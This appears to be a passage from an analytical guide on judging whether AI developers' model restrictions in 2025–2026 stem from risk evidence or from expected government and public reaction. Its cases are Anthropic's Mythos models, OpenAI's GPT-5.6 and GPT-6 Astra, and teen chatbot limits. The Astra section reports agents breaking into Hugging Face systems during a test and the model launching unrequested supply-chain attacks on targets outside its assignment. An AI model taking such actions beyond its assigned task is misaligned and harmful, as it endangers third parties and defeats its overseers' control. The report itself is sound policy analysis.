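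Some official testimony supports the security reading. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". According to S&P Global (2026), he had been asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and he would neither confirm nor deny it. Baran adds that reviewers at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had raised concerns about jailbreaks. Within two weeks, the White House asked OpenAI to limit a similarly capable model, which a simple feud with Anthropic would not explain.

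Some facts count against this reading. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, and Kessler acknowledged that no other department had reviewed the order, though he said the law didn't require it. Other public models could reproduce what Amazon had found, at least in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also reported that the department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the case for a worldwide ban was weak even before the new classifier.

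OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, a difference that can be explained without favouritism. OpenAI had been showing its model to officials before launch and agreed to wait, while Anthropic had already launched and had reportedly refused to pause.

A security concern probably led the government to act. Hostility toward Anthropic may be part of why it chose such a harsh measure and explained it so little, but the public evidence for that is circumstantial. Either way, Anthropic was obeying an order. The government's motive matters more for later restrictions, because a firm that believes officials dislike it will expect a harsher reaction next time.

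### The request to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI gave mixed reasons for restricting GPT‑5.6 Sol. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026) explains that OpenAI placed it below the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks because, in tests on the software behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack by itself. OpenAI justified a phased release by the model's greater abilities and by unforeseen risks, but also said that the government had requested the limited preview.

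The phased release and the limited preview overlap, but OpenAI gave different reasons for them. A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* said that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the release because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the arrangement was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

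Comparing the rollout OpenAI expected with the actual one can help isolate the government's role. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or only around 20 companies to take part at first.

| Feature | What OpenAI had expected | What happened on 26 June | Likely source of the difference |
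|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Possibly a staggered release | Limited preview before general release | Little difference |
| Choice of customers | No government approval of each one | Government approved each one | The request |
| Number of customers | No limit as low as 20 | About 20 companies | The request |

The request therefore explains how narrow the preview was and who chose its members, but not the decision to release in stages, which OpenAI had already considered. The staged release could still come from concern about harm, an expected regulatory reaction or commercial motives. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for a month, so even its original plan may have allowed for what officials would accept. The comparison also relies on OpenAI's later account of what it had expected, since the company had published no earlier rollout plan with numbers.

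OpenAI could legally have refused, but it said it complied because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It seems to have been trying to avoid a worse outcome, and it had just seen a rival lose two models to a government order.

The lengths of the two restrictions give a rough idea of a firm's incentive to comply with a request. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, while the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Suppose each day without general access costs a firm the same amount, and refusing a request leads either to nothing or to an 18-day order. Waiting 13 days then costs less on average if the chance of an order is above 13/18, or about 72%. If withdrawing a model that customers already rely on costs twice as much per day as delaying a new one, the threshold falls to about 36%. A firm can therefore have good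 reason to grant a request it considers unnecessary.

The general release also shows that OpenAI did not use the request as an excuse for a longer delay, because OpenAI had promised broad access within weeks and provided it on time.

### The objection to wider Mythos access

In April 2026 the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, from about 50 organisations to about 120. Anthropic's reply concerned computing capacity. Nobody had issued an order, so the case ranks one level below the GPT-5.6 request.

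The objection cannot explain why the restriction began, because Anthropic had itself chosen to withhold the model from the public, saying it wanted to let key partners secure critical software first. But it then proposed to admit about 70 more organisations, so by April it evidently considered wider access acceptable. If it kept the number at 50 after that, its original reason no longer explains why those 70 had to wait.

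If Anthropic had enough computing power to serve all 120 organisations, the White House's objection alone would explain why it kept the other 70 out. Otherwise, a lack of computing power would have kept the list short even without the objection. An analyst could test this by checking whether Anthropic was rationing its other models in the same weeks.

Later events show how often the answer can change for one line of models.

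| Date in 2026 | Who had access to a Mythos model | Who set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| April, before the objection | About 50 organisations | Anthropic |
| April, after the objection | Planned increase to about 120 in dispute | Anthropic, under pressure from the White House |
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners, for Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | No customers, for Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department, by order |
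| 26 June | About 100 approved organisations | The Commerce Department |
| From 30 June | Approved organisations, with wider access under discussion | Anthropic, in coordination with the government |

In the last row, Anthropic no longer needed a licence but said it was still coordinating with the government before admitting more partners at home and abroad. An analyst who looked only at the legal requirements would classify this as a free choice and miss the government's continuing role.

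### What "voluntary" means under the June executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's first letter. An earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary process.

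1. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together.

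The 30 days run before the first release to partners, so the wait for the public can be longer.

Under section 3(c) of the order, officials cannot treat that section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of new models. They keep their powers under other laws, however, so the clause gives developers only limited protection. In the same month, Lutnick used export control law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

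"Voluntary" therefore means that a developer breaks no rule by staying out, though the government may still act on its model. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path in the order. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, had already called the order voluntary "in form" while pointing to the institutions it creates. On the scale, the order counts as a standing request, and the events of June showed developers what might follow if they declined.

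A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also kept the tests and the starting date secret (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In October, Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) still listed the order, number 14409, among the main federal measures on AI.

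A second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is easily confused with the first. Six companies signed it on 29 September, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December officials and the companies agreed on deadlines, including the end of 2026 for external auditors and 31 January 2027 for board reviews. These milestones concern how a company supervises itself and do not give the government a say in who may use a particular model.

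All this makes it harder to establish that no government commented on a model released after August 2026. The threshold is classified, the framework is unpublished, and CAISI, since renamed, has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). An analyst can still ask the developer whether officials designated its model as covered, how long officials had the model before the first partners did, and whether officials helped choose those partners. If the developer will not answer and the analyst finds no other evidence, the accurate entry is "no known government involvement", which the analyst should revise if a letter is later found.

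## Step 2: compare the restriction with the developer's own risk evidence

If no government order explains a restriction, the analyst should look next at the developer's own test results. A developer that restricts a model because it is dangerous should be able to show what danger it found, and the restriction should fit that danger. The analyst can check the fit by asking the following five questions in order.

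1. Did the developer publish a threshold before the test? If it chose the threshold afterwards, it could have put it on whichever side of the result it liked.
2. What did the developer measure? A success rate means little unless one knows which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and which defences it faced.
3. Did the result trigger the rule? The model may have crossed the threshold or stayed below it, or the developer may have acted without any rule.
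4. Does the safeguard match the stated danger? A developer that fears bioweapons should block help with bioweapons.
5. Has anyone outside the firm confirmed the danger? The developer designed its own tests and chose which results to publish.

In the decision rule, these five questions help estimate D, the expected harm that the restriction prevents, but not qK, the value of avoiding a reaction. Good answers to all five make it unlikely that the developer restricted the model only to avoid a reaction, but a developer with excellent evidence of danger may also have feared how Congress would react.

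### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had needed. These were the safeguards for ASL-3, the third AI Safety Level in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anyone could still use Opus 4, so the deployment restriction consisted of blocked requests.

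Anthropic set the threshold and did much of the work on the safeguards before the test. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the safeguards when its then-latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, because it expected that models in the near future might. A firm responding to a sudden scandal could not have started preparing so early.

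Opus 4 did not clearly trigger the rule. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know the model was risky, but "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out". He worried that it might help novice terrorists build far more destructive weapons than they could otherwise make. Anthropic pointed out that its policy allowed it to release a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, and to remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

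The safeguards matched the danger closely. Anthropic aimed them at long, end-to-end CBRN work that would add to what people can already do without a language model. It also limited outbound network traffic to make the weights harder to steal, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*. A firm that mainly feared bad publicity would have had more reason to block every mention of poison.

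Opus 4 is weakest on outside confirmation, because another laboratory can repeat a test that a model passed but can hardly check whether a firm was really unsure. Opus 4 does well on the other four questions, and concern about risk probably explains the restriction.

### When "cannot rule out" is a good reason

A developer that waits for proof of danger may wait too long. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case releasing it would cause damage of 1,000. Restricting it permanently would cost 60. A month of testing would show whether the model is dangerous, and restricting it for that month would cost 5.

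| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release now | 5% of 1,000 = 50 |
| Restrict permanently | 60 |
| Restrict for a month, test, then decide | 5 + 5% of 60 = 8 |

The temporary restriction is by far the best choice, even though the model is probably harmless and a permanent restriction would do more harm than good. The developer can lift a restriction later but cannot undo an attack. The benefit comes entirely from testing the model during the restriction. If the developer learns nothing in that time, the outcome is the one in the second row, which is worse than releasing the model at once.

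A developer can also use the phrase to hide other reasons for a restriction, because it is true of every model. If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, its real success rate could still be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level. After 300 failures in a row, it could still be 1%. No number of tests brings the figure to zero, so a developer can always say that it cannot rule out a danger. The statement is informative only if the developer also says what test result would be reassuring enough.

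| Evidence | More likely if the precaution is real | More likely if it is cover |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for lifting the restriction | The developer states it in advance | The developer never specifies it |
| Further tests | The developer runs them and publishes the results | The restriction stays, but testing stops |
| Other models with similar results | The developer treats them the same way | It restricts only the model in the news |
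| The developer's own staff | They face limits too, if the danger extends to internal use | Only customers face limits |

Anthropic's later conduct over Opus 4 fits the middle column fairly well, because the company kept testing and was consistent across models. In April 2026, it wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that it still found it hard to be confident whether a model had passed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. By then it had run new trials with experts and biology graduates, and it applied strong classifiers to Mythos Preview, as it did to other models with similar abilities.

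### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In the system card, Anthropic said it had withheld the model from the public "largely due to" its ability to find and exploit software flaws, but added in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

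The two statements are compatible. The system card assesses Mythos Preview in four risk areas under the policy: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend), and the automation of research. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all four areas, but withheld the model because of the danger of cyberattacks, which the four areas do not cover. It had therefore published no cyber threshold that outsiders could use to predict which result would keep a model from the public.

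A restriction that a firm's own rules do not cover may still be based on risk, because the firm may have found a danger that those rules did not foresee and that it would be foolish to ignore. But an analyst then has no rule to compare the decision with and has to rely on the test results.

The law did not require the restriction either. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* explains that California's law on advanced models does not forbid releasing a dangerous one and sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The European Commission could not fine developers of the most capable models until August 2026. Still, the footnote rules out only the voluntary policy as the reason for the restriction. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. It covers risks such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or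 does $1 billion in damage, which a large cyberattack could cause.

#### What Anthropic measured

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. In one test, Mythos Preview had to turn crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do what the attacker wants. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the crashes but had succeeded in exploiting them only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

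According to the system card, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each of 50 categories of crash, and the model succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72%. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed, so the 181 exploits were not 181 separate discoveries. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it exploited four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

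The test was also easier than a real attack because it left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do. Anthropic had called Opus 4.6's exploits crude for the same reason, saying that Firefox's other defences would have stopped them. But Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four flaws and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

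The evidence most relevant to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is that unskilled people could use it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way to take over a computer remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, without a count of failed attempts, but if it is typical, public release would have given many more people the means to attack.

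#### What outsiders confirmed

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

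The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, only that it could attack small, weakly defended ones once it had access to them. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. In May the institute tested a newer version of the model, which finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

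Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of building exploits, and estimates that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% confidence interval is 3 to 13 months, so the lead is likely but its size is uncertain. Some sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. If they were right, withholding Mythos Preview protected nobody. The paper attributes the similar scores partly to the use of an early version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

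Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose sharply after the launch, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Older models might have found the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, received a report of only one confirmed flaw, which was of low severity.

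The outside evidence therefore supports the claim about exploits better than the claim about finding flaws. It also concerns only the danger the model poses. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out that the institute's task was to test the model, not to judge Anthropic's motives.

#### The missing false-positive rates

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic had published no comparison with existing security tools and no false-positive rates, which measure how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. According to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she argued that withholding the model even from independent evaluators made the claims harder to check.

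Her objection is strongest against the claim that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic's contractors had reviewed only 198 of its reports, and agreed exactly with its severity ratings in 89% of them. A model can produce a long list of flaws even if most of them are wrong, so someone has to check every item. The objection is weaker against the claim about exploits, because a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. Her request for a comparison with existing tools matters for both claims, because withholding the model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same results elsewhere.

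Anthropic later published better figures. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, assessed 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but confirmed only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

This answers part of Khlaaf's objection, but other critics were not satisfied. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release details. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list and counted 202 fixed flaws and even more withdrawn or duplicate reports. It questioned Anthropic's latest true-positive figure of 91.4%. The list does not refute that figure, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone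 else reported first, but it suggests that the model's practical contribution was smaller than the headline numbers.

Some of Anthropic's secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. Anthropic published hashes, which are short codes calculated from a document, so that others could check its claims later. It promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic already had the document in April. This proves that Anthropic did not invent its examples afterwards, but it doesn't show how many other reports were wrong.

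#### Whether limited access matched the danger

Limited access suits the danger Anthropic described, because defenders who can use the model first can fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Anthropic also monitored partners' requests for signs of misuse but did not block any, since a classifier that stops attackers from writing exploits would also stop defenders who need to test them.

The restriction fits the risk evidence less well in one respect, because Anthropic withheld the whole model, including abilities unrelated to hacking. It could in principle have released the model with dangerous requests blocked, as it planned to do for later models with strong cyber abilities. It was still improving its safeguards, so it may not have trusted them yet. But limited access also attracts attention and favours large customers, and the test results alone cannot rule out that either advantage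 influenced the choice.

One precaution is easier to interpret because outsiders would not have noticed if Anthropic had skipped it. Before letting its staff use an early version of the model widely, the company for the first time held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. A firm that cared only about its critics would have had little reason to hold the review.

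The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic believed the model was dangerous, and that this belief was enough to justify some restriction. It supports the exact form of the restriction less strongly, and it does not explain why access stayed narrow after the White House objected to expanding it.

#### The charge of a late risk discussion

Anthropic's policy required the company to publish certain documents. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online analysis, accuses the company of missing two deadlines set in version 3.0 of the policy.

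- When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed its analysis. The discussion appeared on 7 April, but some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks by then.
- Anthropic also had to publish such a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff had used Mythos Preview since 24 February, which was 42 days before the discussion appeared.

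According to the post, the first breach is probable and the second is unclear. The policy did not define public deployment, and one reader replied that the term naturally means access for the general public, who had none. Others answered that Anthropic had cited this duty when it published the discussion. The 30 days began only when Anthropic determined that the model posed such risks, and the policy set no deadline for that determination.

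A late document does not show why Anthropic withheld the model. But it can be hard to tell whether a rule has been triggered, even with its full text, as the dispute illustrates.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already included a Critical level for cyberattacks before OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, and in June OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol below that level. Because OpenAI had recently judged a model to be below the level, a later finding that a model has reached it is more informative.

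On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called Astra its first model at that level. The rollout began two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

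In this case, "cannot rule out" lasted 25 days and ended in a definite finding, and OpenAI limited its own work in the meantime, which fits real precaution. But OpenAI also had reason to expect an unusually strong reaction, because its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. It might have called the model Critical partly to show that it had become careful. Since the evidence of danger and the outside pressure rose together, this step cannot separate their effects, and "either motive enough" is a plausible result.

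The UK's AI Security Institute later provided some outside confirmation when it tested an early version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (one that spreads through software other people install) without being asked, on targets outside its assignment. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

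This supports OpenAI's view that Astra was much more dangerous than Sol. It also raises a doubt about the safeguard, because refusing advanced cyber requests protects against users who ask for an attack but may not stop a model that starts one during a harmless assignment.

### Developers write and revise their own rules

The comparison assumes that the developer's rule is independent of the decision it is supposed to explain, but Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The company had earlier promised not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards in place, as *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted when Opus 4 came out. Under version 3.0, Anthropic still had to say whether a model had crossed the policy's thresholds, but it dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. According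 to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Concern about risk can justify such a change, because one firm's pause prevents very little harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. Critics rejected this argument. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies themselves were to blame for the race, as quoted in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Khlaaf said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

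Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. The company had seen signs during training that the model would be very capable, so it could have revised the policy with this model in mind. But it then withheld Mythos Preview although the new policy did not require it to, which is hard to explain if it had loosened the policy to release the model.

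The revision gives outsiders less to compare a restriction with. A developer that found a model too risky and released it without safeguards would have visibly broken the old pledge. The new policy lets managers defend either releasing such a model without safeguards or restricting it by pointing to their competitors, so a restriction depends more on their judgment at the time.

Anthropic changed the wording again on 2 April, five days before it announced Mythos Preview. In version 3.0, the 30-day duty applied to models in internal use that posed significant risks beyond those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.1 changed the comparison from public models to models covered by an earlier risk report. An analyst who read only the latest version would judge Anthropic's conduct in March by a rule introduced later.

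Research on other promises also gives reason for caution. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments they had made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers used public disclosures, so a company that kept a promise without disclosing it would score as badly as one that broke it, and would be just as unhelpful to an outside analyst.

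The rules a developer follows may also be weak. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept, or said which capabilities would make them pause development. A developer with such a framework can either restrict or release a model without breaking its own rules, so following the framework is weak evidence of its motive.

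An analyst can limit the problem by saving dated copies of each framework and applying the version in force when the developer ran its tests. If the developer loosened a rule while the model was in training, the analyst should apply the old version as well. If the model passes only under the new version, the developer should provide an explanation.

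## Step 3: check when the restriction began and what ended it

When test results don't show which of the two motives led to a restriction, as with GPT-6 Astra, the dates sometimes do. A firm that restricts a model before outsiders know of any problem is probably not responding to them. If the firm knew of the problem for months and acted only after a newspaper reported it, it is more likely to have been responding to outsiders.

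### Building the timeline

The analyst makes a table with a column for each date and four rows:

- what the firm knew, from incident reports, system cards, court filings and leaked documents
- what the public knew, from news reports and statements by victims
- what officials did, including hearings, inquiries, bills, requests and orders
- what the firm restricted, from its announcements and from users who lost access

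A firm usually decides on a restriction some time before announcing it, so the fourth row should include both dates if possible. The first row should record who in the firm knew, because an engineer may have seen something that never reached the managers who could act on it.

| Order of events | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm finds a danger and restricts the model, and the public learns of the danger later | Concern about harm | The firm expected the danger to become public anyway |
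| The firm knows of a danger for months, the public finds out, and the firm then restricts the model | An expected reaction | Managers did not know what their staff knew, or the safeguard took months to build |
| The firm and the public learn of a danger together, and the firm then restricts the model | Either motive | Both motives |
| Officials propose a rule, nobody learns anything new about the danger, and the firm restricts the model | An expected reaction | The firm had already decided |
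| The firm restricts the model before anyone has found a danger | Precaution | Commercial advantage, such as saving scarce computing capacity |

### Whether a close sequence is a coincidence

Lawsuits, hearings and bills about chatbots are so frequent that almost any restriction will come soon after one of them. Close timing alone therefore does not show that the event caused the restriction. If such events occur at random, with an average of n every seven days, the chance that at least one falls in the seven days before an unrelated restriction is 1 − e^(−n).

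The result depends on which events the analyst counts. A wide list might include every hearing, bill, lawsuit and official letter about chatbots and children, which would give one event every ten days. A narrow list, limited to events that name the firm or propose the same restriction, might have four a year. The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. All figures are illustrative.

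| List | n | Chance of a match by coincidence | Chance of a match if outside pressure caused the restriction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.7 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Narrow | 0.077 | 7.4% | 60% | 8.1 |

A match is fairly strong evidence on the narrow list but barely evidence at all on the wide one. The analyst has to choose the list and the period before looking at the dates, because anyone who keeps extending the period will eventually find a match. With the wide list and a period of 30 days, the chance of a coincidental match rises to 95%.

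A high ratio makes coincidence unlikely, but the firm may have responded to the facts the event revealed rather than the threat it posed. A bill rarely contains new facts about a product, but a lawsuit may quote conversations that the managers had never read. A restriction that follows a bill is therefore better evidence that the firm was responding to an expected reaction than one that follows a lawsuit.

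### Limits on minors' use of chatbots

OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta all restricted what minors could do with their chatbots between September 2025 and January 2026. US officials acted repeatedly in September and October. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, ordered seven companies, including these three, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions. Bereaved parents testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 September. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October, and on 28 October two senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

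#### Character.AI

Character.AI lets users create fictional characters and talk to them. On 29 October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day at first and then lower the limit, according to Fortune (2025). The company said it would still give teenagers "ways to be creative", such as making videos and stories. It said it was making the change because of news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers, even when content filters worked.

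Character.AI had known the main allegation for a year when it announced the ban. A mother in Florida sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families sued in December 2024 and September 2025. The company announced the ban without publishing any new finding about harm, seven weeks after the FTC's order and one day after the senators introduced their bill. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also linked the ban to pressure from lawmakers and many lawsuits.

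Character.AI almost certainly decided on the restriction before the senators introduced the bill, though it may have known that one was coming. A company can't plan a new age-checking system and a month-long phase-out in the one day between the bill and the announcement. The FTC's order and the September lawsuits are more plausible triggers.

Character.AI took some care in carrying out the ban. A bioethicist at Berkeley feared that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. The company said it had consulted online safety experts and given users lists of other forums and mental health resources. These steps fit concern about users, although another death would also have brought another lawsuit. The reaction the company expected probably determined when the ban came. It is less clear that the company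 would have banned chats it thought were harmless, because a year of lawsuits had also given it more reason to think they were harmful.

#### OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. A week later, OpenAI announced parental controls (Yu, *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit*, 2025). It launched them on 29 September, allowing parents to set hours when their child could not use ChatGPT and to receive an alert if the child seemed to be in distress (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death*, 2025).

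OpenAI said the controls were meant "to help families guide how ChatGPT works in their homes". The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, dismissed the announcement as "nothing more than OpenAI's crisis management team trying to change the subject", as quoted by Saudi Gazette.

A lawsuit against OpenAI over a child's death belongs on the narrow list, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. But OpenAI learned the details of the case from the same document that demanded damages, so we can't tell from the dates whether the details or the demand mattered more. Court filings may eventually help if they reveal what OpenAI knew before August about teenagers in distress.

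On 16 September, the day the parents testified, OpenAI announced its plan to predict users' ages. The Senate had set that date in advance, so the hearing probably explains the timing of the announcement, though OpenAI may have started work on the system much earlier.

OpenAI extended these measures in August 2026 with ChatGPT for Teens, a mode that starts automatically when ChatGPT determines that a user is or may be a teenager. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, report that the mode also limits how human the chatbot may pretend to be, and they ask for evidence that the protections work. OpenAI was still facing lawsuits over young users at the time, so its decision to keep and extend the limits doesn't show which motive was behind them either.

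#### Meta

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed the guidelines were genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them. A senator announced an inquiry the next day. By 2 September Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romantic topics with teenagers, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI and Meta say they're fixing AI chatbots*.

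The dates are more informative here than in OpenAI's case. Meta's staff had written the guidelines, so the company knew what its chatbots were allowed to say long before the public did. It changed the rules only when a reporter asked about them. Unless senior managers had never seen the document, the limits on romantic conversations seem to have been driven by expected reaction rather than risk assessment.

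On 23 January 2026 Meta went further and said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide "until the updated experience is ready", according to Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026). The company had previewed parental controls in October. Spokesperson Sophie Vogel said, in remarks carried by The Verge Today, that Meta was developing a new version of the characters and did not want to build the controls twice.

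That reason explains why the old characters would never get parental controls, but not why teenagers had to stop using them. Meta could have avoided the extra work by leaving the old characters as they were. It must have had another reason not to allow a few more months of access without the controls. Trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico over harm to young users of Meta's apps were due to begin within two weeks, so an expected reaction is a plausible explanation. Parents' complaints or Meta's own worries could also have led to the decision.

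### When one incident reveals a danger and provokes a reaction

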